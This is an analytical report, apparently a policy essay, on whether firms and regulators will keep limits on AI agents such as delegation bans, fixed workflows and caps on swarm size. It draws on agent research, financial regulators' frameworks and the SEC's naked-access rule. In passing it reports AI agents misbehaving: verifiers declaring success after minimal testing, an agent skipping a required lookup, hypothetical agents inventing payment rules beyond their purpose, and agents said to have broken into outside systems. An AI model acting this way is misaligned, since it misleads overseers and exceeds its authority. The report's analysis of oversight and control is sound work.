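The calculation may overstate how much checks help because it assumes that a second attempt has a fresh 98% chance of being right, whereas a model that misreads a policy clause may misread it the same way again. In that case, the check helps by sending the claim to a person. In a twenty-step version of the insurer's process, the 90% check would send about 1,200 of the 4,000 storm claims to staff and let about 110 faulty claims through unnoticed, compared with about 1,330 without checks.

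The 67% figure also understates the reliability of a capable single agent, which can notice at step twelve that it got step four wrong and go back. A fixed workflow can do this only if someone has programmed it to.

Checking is the one job for which builders on all sides recommend a second agent. A verifier needs little background, so little information is lost in the handoff. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that a reviewing agent at Cognition finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin, its coding agent, submits, and that about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer works best when it has seen none of the coding agent's context. But verifiers may declare success after running only one or two tests, and Anthropic warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond "good" will approve almost anything. A ban on delegation still allows verifiers, because ordinary code can start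 one after each step without an agent requesting it.

Research has identified many failures that these checks could catch. Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they identified 14 kinds of failure by closely studying 150 of the records with expert annotators. The failures fall into three groups: poor system design, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as conflicting aims or missing information; and inadequate checking of results. Only failures in the second group require more than one agent. A ban on delegation would remove those, but a lone agent could still misunderstand its task or approve its own bad work.

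The models in that study are now old, but later research also suggests that checking matters. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to three newer models and found that verification failures strongly predicted failure of the whole task. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing groups of agents, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so a firm that relies on those signals will miss many faulty runs.

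Some checks work without a fixed workflow. Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages, and this rescued more failed orders than running the task again. The agents could still do everything else in any sequence.

### One agent still chooses its own steps

Most of this evidence compares one agent with several, so it supports only a ban on delegation, not constrained designs in general. A firm whose best design is a single capable agent loses little by forbidding that agent to start others. But the agent still chooses its own steps, so its success gives the firm no reason to specify those steps in advance, and may give it a reason to stop doing so.

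Anthropic's October article advises against adding much human-written structure. Sarkis describes a common kind of proposal that combines a classifier, a fixed multi-step pipeline, separate branches for recommendations and a coordinator of several agents. The usual feedback is that most of this does work "the model no longer needed done for it". One clear set of instructions, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would meet most of the need. An insurer that followed this advice would keep its delegation ban and drop its five steps.

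Neubig's criticism can also be read two ways. The example is CodeR, which divides software repair among five roles, the last of them a verifier that can only answer yes or no. The verifier can't search for the faulty file to check its answer, because that tool belongs to another role. Neubig counts this against systems with several agents, but the problem comes from boundaries that people drew in advance. The insurer's fraud check would have the same problem if it needed to telephone the roofer.

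These builders largely agree with the people who expect competition to remove limits when it comes to fixed workflows. Both think that structure written by people becomes less useful as models improve. The builders expect one agent to replace it, while the other group expects a self-organising group of agents.

KIberblick's account of the October article describes a customer-support system that became faster after its specialists were merged into one agent, but stopped following one procedure. When asked about a delivery date, the main agent answered without looking it up, whereas the shipping specialist would have checked. A fixed workflow would have forced the lookup. In one example, a regression appeared in only one of two runs, which is why Anthropic advises running every test task several times.

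Support for the delegation ban has limits too. Anthropic still recommends subagents when one agent's context is full enough to measurably worsen its work, when several tasks can run in parallel, and when one agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. Parallel work doesn't always require delegation, since the insurer's code can start a separate agent for each storm claim. A warehouse claim with 30,000 pages of documents is harder to handle without delegation, because someone has to decide how to divide the reading, and the agent that has started reading may be best placed to do that.

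### Whether better models will change the answer

Critics reply that these arguments describe the weaknesses of particular models. *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, by Cognition's competitor Cosine, compares dismissing multi-agent systems to dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. Yan had already partly agreed in the 2025 essay, predicting that agents would learn to pass context to each other as a by-product of learning to communicate better with people.

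Ten months later, Yan reported that models had become much better at judging the limits of their own context and at condensing it for collaborators. Cognition now offers a Devin that splits a large task among child Devins and coordinates them. Getting there took work because manager agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they hardly knew and assumed that their children had the same context.

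Neubig's position has also changed. The case for single agents dates from when GPT-4o was among the best models. Geng (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, describes a paper written with Neubig in which a manager agent divides a software project among "engineer" agents. On long projects, these teams did better than a single agent. Giving the single agent more rounds didn't close the gap, because it went in circles or broke working code. The paper recommends using a team sooner than developers usually do. This is serious evidence against banning delegation on long projects, since it addresses the suspicion that teams win only by using more computation.

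Geng's result is much weaker evidence for swarms. Geng's engineer agents each work in a separate copy of the code, a manager merges the results, and tests check every change. When the researchers let the agents edit one shared copy, performance fell significantly. Yan says that teams work best when only one agent makes changes and the others give advice. He calls unstructured swarms "mostly a distraction" and thinks the impressive demonstrations share a simple, checkable measure of success that most real software lacks. Anthropic also finds that agents cooperate well when they can use each other like tools, with a clear request and a clear reply, but do poorly when they must deal with each other as equals.

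Better models also make single agents more capable. Anthropic's *エージェントの構築* (2026), the Japanese edition of the October article, recommends using fewer subagents partly because models have been more capable since Claude Opus 4.5. A new generation of models can therefore make teams better at the tasks that need them while reducing the number of such tasks.

Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models would be enough. They argued that a badly organised group of capable individuals can still fail catastrophically, in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes. *DCFA* (September 2026) still lists brittle coordination and cascading errors among the weaknesses of agent systems, but it cites Cemri and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent support.

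The builders have another reply, which holds even if models improve. On routine work, a simple design eventually becomes good enough, and firms then choose on price. If one agent settles 99% of storm claims correctly, even a perfect team can settle only one more claim in a hundred correctly. In the earlier example, a gain of two in a hundred was too small to cover the cost of the swarm, even at half the model prices.

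The same reasoning can support keeping a fixed workflow, though the evidence for single agents does not. The insurer's five steps cost at most 60 cents a claim. Suppose a single agent takes ten rounds over the same file, with a context that starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a round. It reads 190,000 tokens in all and, if it writes 5,000, costs $1.72. If each correctly settled claim is worth $20, the agent would have to settle an extra 5.6% of claims correctly to earn back the difference. The real gap would be smaller because vendors charge less for text they have recently processed, but even half the gap would exceed $200,000 a year over 400,000 claims.

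The simpler design isn't always cheaper, however. Yan notes that the best models are becoming too expensive for everyday tasks, and that a cheap model that calls on an expensive one when it gets stuck might give most of the quality for less money. Cognition's first attempt fell short because the cheap model didn't call the expensive one at the right times. If that improves, the cheapest design that works well enough for some tasks will use two agents.

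Falling prices also weaken the incentive to economise. When a claim costs two cents to process with one agent and six with a team, few managers will spend a week finding out which they need. An insurer that avoids subagents only because they cost too much has no reason to forbid them on the fifty warehouse disputes where they would be worth the price. Once its staff have turned on delegation for those disputes, only the price stops them from using it on the storm claims too.

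## The view that regulated buyers will keep predefined workflows in demand

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies must be able to explain decisions that a customer, a court or a regulator may question months later. This gives them a reason to limit their agents even if tokens get cheaper. On this view, such buyers will keep paying for predictable systems, and vendors will keep selling them, even if swarms do the work better.

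Auditability counts in favour of keeping a limit under the earlier condition. A vendor earns revenue from buyers who insist on a predictable system, and a regulated firm avoids the extra cost of explaining what a less restricted system did. The revenue and the savings both depend on what examiners ask for and what the rules require.

### What examiners ask for

In the autumn of 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were already asking US banks about AI agents. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, the regulators wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, how banks monitor and approve the agents' actions, whether they can track and audit the decisions, and how they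 would shut the systems down.

Such requests come down to roughly five things, and a fixed workflow supplies a good part of each at almost no extra cost.

| What an examiner looks for | What the insurer's five steps supply | What the insurer still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A documented process | Code that states every step and its order | Explain why those steps are adequate |
| A tested version | Few routes to test | Test again when the vendor changes the model |
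| A record of each step | The input and output of every step | Store the records and protect customers' data |
| A named person responsible | A natural owner for each step | Give the owner enough time and authority |
| A way to repeat a decision | The same route every time | Save the outputs, because models can answer differently |

Predefined workflows have their clearest advantage in documentation. On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners that takes its title from the US government's new term for AI. It suggests that a bank record what a system is and is not designed to do, which data it may access and when a person must review its work. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the OCC suggests stating these boundaries in testable terms. The insurer's code already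 contains most of this. An insurer with a swarm could also write down a purpose, a list of tools and a maximum payment, but it couldn't say beforehand how the agents would reach a decision.

This matters because the OCC also suggests that examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. In the earlier example, agents began reducing payments on every claim with an invoice from a certain roofing firm. Lawyers could argue at length about whether "settle claims correctly" covers such a rule. That question can hardly arise with the five steps, because no model in them can make a rule for other claims.

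Predefined workflows are also easier to test. A workflow with two branches has two routes to test, while a single agent that picks one of five tools in each of ten rounds has more than nine million possible sequences. But an examiner can also judge either design by its results. An examiner who checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Rare failures are much harder to rule out this way. To show with the same confidence that serious failures happen in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 claims, the examiner would have to check about 15,000 claims and find no serious failures.

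Test results also go out of date. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that one validation may not be enough when outputs vary or a vendor updates the model. This applies to models inside a fixed workflow as much as to agents working without one. Monitoring is one remedy. The annual report of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, describes practices that include logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

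Giving a responsible person a real chance to catch mistakes takes more staff time than naming one. In the last step of the insurer's workflow, an employee approves each letter. At two minutes a letter, 4,000 storm claims would take 133 hours, or more than three weeks' work for one person. A tired employee could approve every letter, which would complete the required step without protecting anybody. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) reports the OCC's concern that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight.

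Repetition is the weakest of the five. A fixed workflow follows the same steps each time but may still give a different answer. If each of the five steps gives the same output on a second run 99% of the time, and a changed output at any step changes the result, rerunning the 4,000 storm claims would change nearly 200 results. The saved record therefore matters more than the rerun. National Law Review advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important actions, including inputs, tool calls, approvals and overrides. In the five-step workflow, a reviewer can check step four against the saved output of step three and ignore everything else. An agent's harness can also log its tool calls, but it is less clear whether a swarm's records would satisfy an auditor.

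### What the rules require

Regulators do not require firms to fix the order of steps, and very few have even recommended it. Such a requirement would be almost enough on its own to support the view that regulated buyers will keep predefined workflows in demand.

The EU AI Act is the broadest relevant law. Its main duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess credit or decide who receives public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs for at least six months. A firm could meet these duties with a fixed workflow or, if its logs and controls were good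 enough, with agents that choose their own steps.

EU legislators have also postponed the duties, which were to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). Vendors of freer agents therefore have at least another year to improve their records. Even then, the duties won't cover the imaginary insurer's storm claims, because the Act's list of high-risk uses in insurance includes only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

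US bank regulators have moved further from detailed requirements. For fifteen years, banks followed 2011 guidance on managing the risk of errors in their quantitative models. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a replacement, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The replacement leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. This exclusion depends on the kind of model, so a fixed workflow of language-model calls falls outside the guidance just as a swarm does. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that general expectations about risk management still apply to both.

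The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, and that the most consequential uses may call for tighter restrictions on autonomy, which gives the view some support. But the OCC also tells examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft. By the same reasoning, a fixed workflow that pays claims could rank as riskier than a swarm that writes advice for an adjuster. The suggested controls include minimal permissions, rate limits and a "kill switch", none of which requires work to follow a set order.

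State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), have issued a similar guide. It gives examiners opening questions, a list of documents to request and a worksheet for rating risks, but National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026) describes it as a discretionary tool that creates no new requirements.

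FINRA comes closer to the concern behind fixed workflows. FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report. The agent risks it lists include acting without human approval, exceeding the user's authority, and carrying out complicated, multi-step tasks that are hard to audit. A fixed workflow helps with all of these. Still, the practices in the report are logs, version records and human review, and a firm could use any of them with agents that have more freedom to choose their own steps.

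Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has deliberately held back on rules. *The Mills Review*, its study of AI in retail finance, finds that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, but says nobody should "rush to write rules". TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* summarises the review's five roles for people, which range from using AI as a tool to setting boundaries for agents and overseeing the results. People in that last role no longer write the steps the agents follow. The FCA planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

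Singapore provides the best support for fixed paths. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is not a financial regulator, issued a general framework for agents in January 2026. For process-driven tasks, the framework recommends procedures that an agent must follow, instead of letting it define every step, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. This comes close to describing the insurer's five steps. But it is only advice, and the framework also lists other ways to limit agents, such as giving them only the tools they need. The framework itself, IMDA's *MGF for Agentic AI*, ties risk to the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions as well as to its autonomy.

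The country's financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), followed in October with guidelines for every financial institution, including insurers. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that firms must keep an inventory of their AI systems, record who is accountable for each, and consider a system's autonomy when they assess its risk. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for stricter controls. Firms choose the design themselves. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

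Medical devices raise a different difficulty, because a hospital's supplier may need approval before it changes a product. Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan limits how one version may differ from the next and doesn't prescribe the order of steps within a version. A system that reorganises itself for every patient would still be awkward to approve, since the manufacturer would have to show that it stays safe and effective however it organises the work.

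| Rule or guidance | Status and dates | Does it require a fixed path? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside products | No, it requires logs and human oversight |
| US model-risk guidance | Not enforceable; issued 17 April 2026 | No, and it excludes generative and agentic AI |
| OCC framework | Guide for examiners; issued 4 November 2026 | No, it suggests controls in proportion to consequences |
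| State bank supervisors' framework | Optional guide for examiners; issued 16 September 2026 | No, it covers documents, inventories and risk ratings |
| FINRA's oversight report | Annual report on risks and practices; December 2025 | No, it describes logs, version records and human review |
| FCA's Mills Review | Review without new rules; 6 July 2026 | No |
| Singapore's framework for agents (IMDA) | Guidance for all sectors; January 2026 | No, but it recommends set procedures for process-driven tasks |
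| Singapore's financial guidelines (MAS) | Supervisory expectations from 7 October 2027, with the rest from 7 October 2028 | No, they cover inventories, accountability and controls |
| US medical-device law, section 515C | Binding law since December 2022 that offers an optional route | No, it limits changes between versions |

Most of these documents concern what a system may do, who watches it and what evidence remains. A fixed workflow is a cheap way to meet these expectations, but a firm may use another if it can afford to.

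### What regulated firms are doing

Firms might still prefer fixed workflows even though no regulator requires them. Good evidence of this preference would be tenders that specify a fixed workflow, or banks that pay more for one. There is little public evidence of either, and what is available suggests strong interest in agents with more freedom.

*FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 at least ten brokers had connected AI agents to live client accounts, although nobody had yet written a framework for doing so. Regulation didn't stop these brokers from using agents, and they didn't wait for regulators to tell them how to explain an agent's decisions. But without the total number of brokers, the count doesn't show how common the practice is, and the connected agents may have very narrow permissions.

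US securities firms are looking at similar uses. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* mentions agents that run fraud checks, coordinate whole business processes, or devise trading strategies and carry out the orders with varying degrees of human oversight. Firms are only exploring many of these uses, and a pilot is weak evidence of what a compliance department will eventually approve. Khaleej Times describes banks competing to adopt agents and quotes a security specialist at the accounting firm Grant Thornton who thinks adoption often outpaces the controls.

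Some regulated firms are also helping to develop alternatives to predefined workflows. In July 2026, MAS, leading financial institutions and technology companies published a proposal for safeguards that operate while an agent is running. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes its aim as letting agents carry out financial tasks safely and reliably. Firms that wanted only predefined workflows would have less need for such a project. But these firms may only want the option of using such agents, and the proposal is still some way from a working system.

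Contracts might reveal more about demand than announcements do. Mayer Brown advises banks to specify in contracts what a supplier's agents may do and when they must stop and ask a person. Its example is a customer-service agent that can answer questions and book appointments but cannot waive fees or issue refunds. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* recommends terms on permitted actions, auditability and the right to monitor a supplier's system as it runs. This is lawyers' advice, and actual contracts may differ, but both firms concentrate on actions and evidence, and neither recommends a fixed sequence of steps.

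Mayer Brown advises banks to treat each agent run by a supplier as a separate use case with its own entry in the inventory, which would help to preserve delegation bans. This is easy for five agents that people have named. With the earlier limits of three layers and five children per agent, however, a single job could start 155 agents, and nobody could have written their entries beforehand. A bank that followed the advice literally would have to forbid agents to create others. But it could instead list types of agent, as it might list a job title rather than every clerk, and an examiner might well accept that.

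### What an explanation costs

Even if no rule dictates how a system is designed, a firm may keep its predefined workflow because a swarm's decisions cost more to explain. In the earlier example, a firm that paid for 10% of the harm gained 80 cents a task by switching to the swarm after model prices halved. Suppose those tasks are insurance claims and customers dispute 1% of them. An employee who costs $40 an hour needs 15 minutes to explain a decision from the workflow's five-step record, but four hours to trace it through a swarm's notes and messages. Averaged over all claims, the swarm adds $1.50 a claim in explanation costs, which is more than the 80 cents the firm gains by switching.

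Each dispute then costs $10 with the workflow and $160 with the swarm. Spread over all claims, the difference is $1.50 a claim, which is more than the 80 cents a claim the insurer would gain from the swarm. The insurer would therefore keep the workflow as long as customers disputed more than about 0.5% of claims. A duty to answer complaints properly is enough to produce this result without a law about fixed paths.

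The result changes if explanations take less time to produce. An agent that read the logs and assembled the relevant messages might cut the employee's time from four hours to one. The extra cost would fall to 30 cents a claim, and the insurer would switch. A firm would need some assurance that the agent's summary was accurate, but the summary needn't be perfect to save a lot of reading. The argument that regulated buyers will keep predefined workflows in demand therefore depends partly on explanation remaining slow, and vendors have a strong incentive to make it faster.

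A duty to explain more decisions has the opposite effect. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to a statement of reasons when a lender refuses them credit, whether or not they complain. If explaining each refusal took an extra $150 of staff time, few improvements in accuracy on a routine loan would cover the cost. Lenders therefore have a stronger reason than most firms to use a system whose decisions they can easily explain. But a lender can let agents gather the evidence freely and then have a simple, fixed scoring step make the decision. The reasons would come from the scoring step, so the lender would not have to constrain the rest of the system.

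Other compliance costs do not depend on the number of claims. Suppose that documenting, testing and supervising a swarm costs an insurer an extra $400,000 a year, apart from the disputes. At a gain of 80 cents a claim, the insurer needs 500,000 claims a year to cover that. An insurer with 400,000 claims would keep its workflow, while a rival with a million would drop its own and gain $400,000 a year. Strict compliance work can therefore preserve limits at small firms while the largest firms, which handle most of the claims, abandon them.

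Regulators try to keep this burden off small firms, which also weakens its effect. The OCC tells examiners to consider a bank's size and complexity, and MAS lets firms match their controls to their risks. A supplier can also spread the cost by selling the same documented and tested swarm to many insurers. A hundred insurers with 10,000 claims each would together have the million claims that make the work worthwhile. In March 2026, MAS published a handbook on managing AI risk, written with 24 financial firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Shared material like this lowers the cost of compliance for everyone, including firms that want freer agents.

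### How far regulated demand reaches

Banks also use AI for a lot of work that examiners won't inspect closely. The Monetary Authority of Singapore considers basic policies sufficient for drafting emails, summarising internal notes and designing marketing material, provided that poor results are unlikely to do serious harm. A bank could use a fixed workflow for loans and a swarm of agents for everything else. Most buyers outside regulated industries never have to satisfy an examiner. Demand from banks and insurers may therefore preserve only a niche for predefined workflows.

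Limits that survived only in this niche would still protect people, because it includes many of the decisions that can harm an individual most, such as refusing a loan or not paying a claim. The niche also gives vendors a reason to keep offering restricted designs. Once a vendor has built a delegation ban for a bank, other customers can switch it on too, often at no extra charge, but the bank's preference gives them no reason to do so.

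Regulated firms also buy services from suppliers the regulator has no authority over. The insurer could keep all five steps and, in step four, ask an outside company to estimate the cost of a roof repair. If that company used a swarm, the insurer's diagram would look the same. An examiner could follow the claim from the form to the letter and find an estimate that nobody at the insurer could explain.

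Regulators have anticipated part of this. Both the OCC and MAS hold a financial firm accountable for AI that it obtains from others. The OCC's framework also covers suppliers that build their products on another company's model, which a bank may not know it is using. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) recommends contract terms on audit rights, notice of changes and responsibility for errors. Mayer Brown expects that suppliers' practices may have to match what banks must show examiners. If so, the demands on banks extend to companies that no financial regulator supervises. But those demands are for records and someone to hold responsible, and the roofing company may be able to supply both while keeping its swarm.

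The pressure on firms also depends on how forceful examiners are. Law firms advise banks to pay attention to the OCC's nonbinding framework because it shows what examiners may ask. But US supervision has been getting more permissive. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC says it does not want its technology examinations to deter banks from using useful new tools, and it has asked how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments. The article also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the federal bank regulators to reverse recent policies that curb examiners' enforcement powers. A bank that expects few consequences from an examination has less reason to pay for a design that makes the examination easy.

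Supervisors could also become stricter, and several have left room to do so. The OCC plans to update its framework regularly as the technology changes. MAS could use Singapore's 2027 consultation to turn the general advice about set procedures into an expectation for process-driven work. The insurers and banks it supervises would then all face the same expectation at once, so none could gain an advantage over the others in Singapore by dropping its fixed steps first.

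## The view that only rules binding every firm will hold

A rule for banks and insurers doesn't bind the roofing company that sells them estimates, so some people conclude that limits on groups of agents will last only if every firm must follow them. But very few of these people have proposed limiting the agents directly. Most want to control how fast developers build more powerful models, which would affect groups of agents only indirectly.

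### What the proposals would limit

*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) makes the most direct proposal, which is to outlaw large swarms. Davenport wrote it after OpenAI's agents had broken into several outside systems. He co-wrote an early book on agents and does not object to small groups of them. He argues that agents behave well only if people keep track of what they do, and that they can do this for perhaps fewer than ten agents. Above that number, he thinks even a team of people would lose track. He wants people, not other agents, to do the monitoring.

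He gives no measurement to support the figure of ten, and the right number depends on what "keeping track" means. An agent that writes 30 tokens a second produces about 1,000 words a minute, roughly four times what most people can read, so most people couldn't read everything that even one busy agent writes. But if each agent asks for approval every ten minutes, and each approval takes a minute, one person has time for ten agents.

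Adding supervisors can still leave most pairs of agents unwatched. Among 100 agents, 4,950 pairs could exchange messages. If ten people each watch ten agents, only 450 of those pairs fall within one person's group, and nobody watches the other 4,500. This is a good argument for capping group size instead of requiring more supervisors. The argument is weaker where subagents report only to a lead agent, because a group with one lead and 99 subagents has only 99 links to watch.

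Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for the companies that build the most powerful models. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and a general slowing of the frontier through safety thresholds. The speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). None of the five elements is a limit on delegation or on the number of agents. An insurer could still put a thousand copies of a new model to work on storm claims during the wait, because the wait would only stop the developer from using copies to build the next model.

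*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes their bill in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw AI systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set clear rules. The summary includes no limit on delegation or on the number of agents. But the definition applies to a "system", and a regulator might decide that a thousand agents working together are one system. The group could then be illegal even if each agent would be legal on its own.

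*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by employees of AI developers, asks for less than rules that bind every firm. The signatories want governments to prepare ways of pacing development but are not asking anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the full text. The statement does not mention delegation or the number of agents.

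These proposals all rest on the belief that one company can't hold back for long on its own. The developers' own policies provide some evidence for this. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, cites a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord in which they promised internal controls and outside audits, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Amodei signed it but still wants legislation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, quote his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

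Still, companies have sometimes held back without a law. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, according to Rodriguez, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also says good practices spread through hiring, because companies usually become more interested in a safety practice when recruits who turn them down say another company's use of it was the reason. This would do little for a ban on delegation, since few engineers choose an employer based on how many layers of delegation it allows its agents.

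### How US regulators ended "naked" access to stock exchanges

In finance, competition was eroding a check on trading until a regulator made it compulsory. Only registered brokers can join a US stock exchange and send orders to it. Other trading firms go through a broker, whose computers normally check each order first, for example for whether the customer can afford it or the price has an extra zero. In the 2000s some brokers let fast traders send orders under the broker's name without these checks, which people in the industry called "naked" access. The broker was still responsible for the trades but might learn of them only afterwards.

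Skipping the checks saved traders only microseconds (millionths of a second), but a trader whose order arrives second may get nothing. A broker that insisted on the checks therefore risked losing its fastest customers to one that didn't. In 2009 the consultancy Aite Group estimated that trading without the checks, known as naked access, accounted for 38% of the average daily volume in US stocks. With no checks, a fault in one customer's program could do a lot of damage before anybody noticed. A program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 100 shares at $30, places $180 million of orders in a minute.

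The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It requires every broker with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't rely on a customer's assurances. Its chief executive must certify them every year.

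Opponents argued that the checks would slow trading and that smaller brokers would struggle to pay for the technology. Some thought checks after the trade were enough. But the delay mattered much less once everybody had it, because each trader mainly wanted to be faster than the others. The rule also created a market for faster checks, and vendors soon sold specialised hardware that added very little delay. In Leike's terms, brokers had been avoiding the alignment tax, and the rule gave the industry a reason to lower it.

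Naked access stopped being an accepted practice, although some brokers broke the rule. In 2014 Wedbush Securities paid $2.44 million after the SEC found that it had given customers market access without adequate controls.

A much larger failure had already happened at Knight Capital, a leading share-trading firm. In the summer of 2012, its staff installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. On 1 August, orders reaching the eighth server set off a disused function that kept trading because it didn't register that the orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nobody had connected that limit to the system sending the orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first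 case under the rule.

The fine was less than 3% of the loss, which had already forced Knight to seek a rescue from other firms. If the risk of such a loss didn't make Knight test its controls properly, the risk of the fine was unlikely to. The case is also poor evidence about naked access, because the faulty orders came from Knight's own system. It is more useful as evidence about inspection. An inspector might have found the gap by asking to see Knight's limit stop an order, but not by asking whether Knight had a limit.

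The comparison with AI agents is weakest on what firms give up. A trader who gains a microsecond advantage takes it from other traders, so the public lost little when everyone was slowed down. A swarm that settles more claims correctly produces something of value, which a ban would remove along with the risk. In the earlier game between two insurers, the SEC's rule resembles raising profits from 8 each back to 10, but a cap on agents could lower them from 12 each to 10.

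Stock orders are also easier to regulate than agents. Each one has a price and a size that a computer can check immediately, and they all pass through a few trading venues. The SEC required a check at the point where an order could do damage, but didn't limit how many programs a trader could run or how they divided the work. The nearest equivalent for the insurer would be compulsory code that blocks any payment above the policy's maximum and stops all payments when the day's total looks wrong. This code wouldn't restrict how a swarm organised itself. The precedent therefore supports mandatory checks on agents' actions more than a cap on their number.

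### Whether a cap on agents could work

The SEC could enforce its rule because orders can be counted, inspectors can examine brokers' records, and traders have few ways to reach a US exchange except through a broker. A common rule also needs a penalty that exceeds the gain from breaking it, after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. In the earlier example, an insurer gained 80 cents a claim by dropping its limit, or $320,000 a year on 400,000 claims. If inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine must be more than $3.2 million.

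Very heavy penalties could make up for rare inspections, but only if courts would impose them. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that Sanders wants penalties on par with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A court seems very unlikely to impose penalties that severe on an insurer with eleven agents.

Agents are harder to count than orders. In *ModelTalk* (Schneider, Lambert and Sun), Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, which is a problem for any law about pacing it. The number of agents depends on how "agent" is defined, though it looks easier to measure than the frontier.

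| What counts as one agent | Insurer's five steps, on 4,000 claims at once | 4,000 separate agents, one per claim | Swarm of 1,000 | One agent that plays fifty roles in turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model call running at a given moment | Up to 4,000 | Up to 4,000 | Up to 1,000 | 1 |
| A separate context opened during the job | 20,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A loop that chooses its own next step | 0 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
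| A loop that can read other loops' work (largest group) | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

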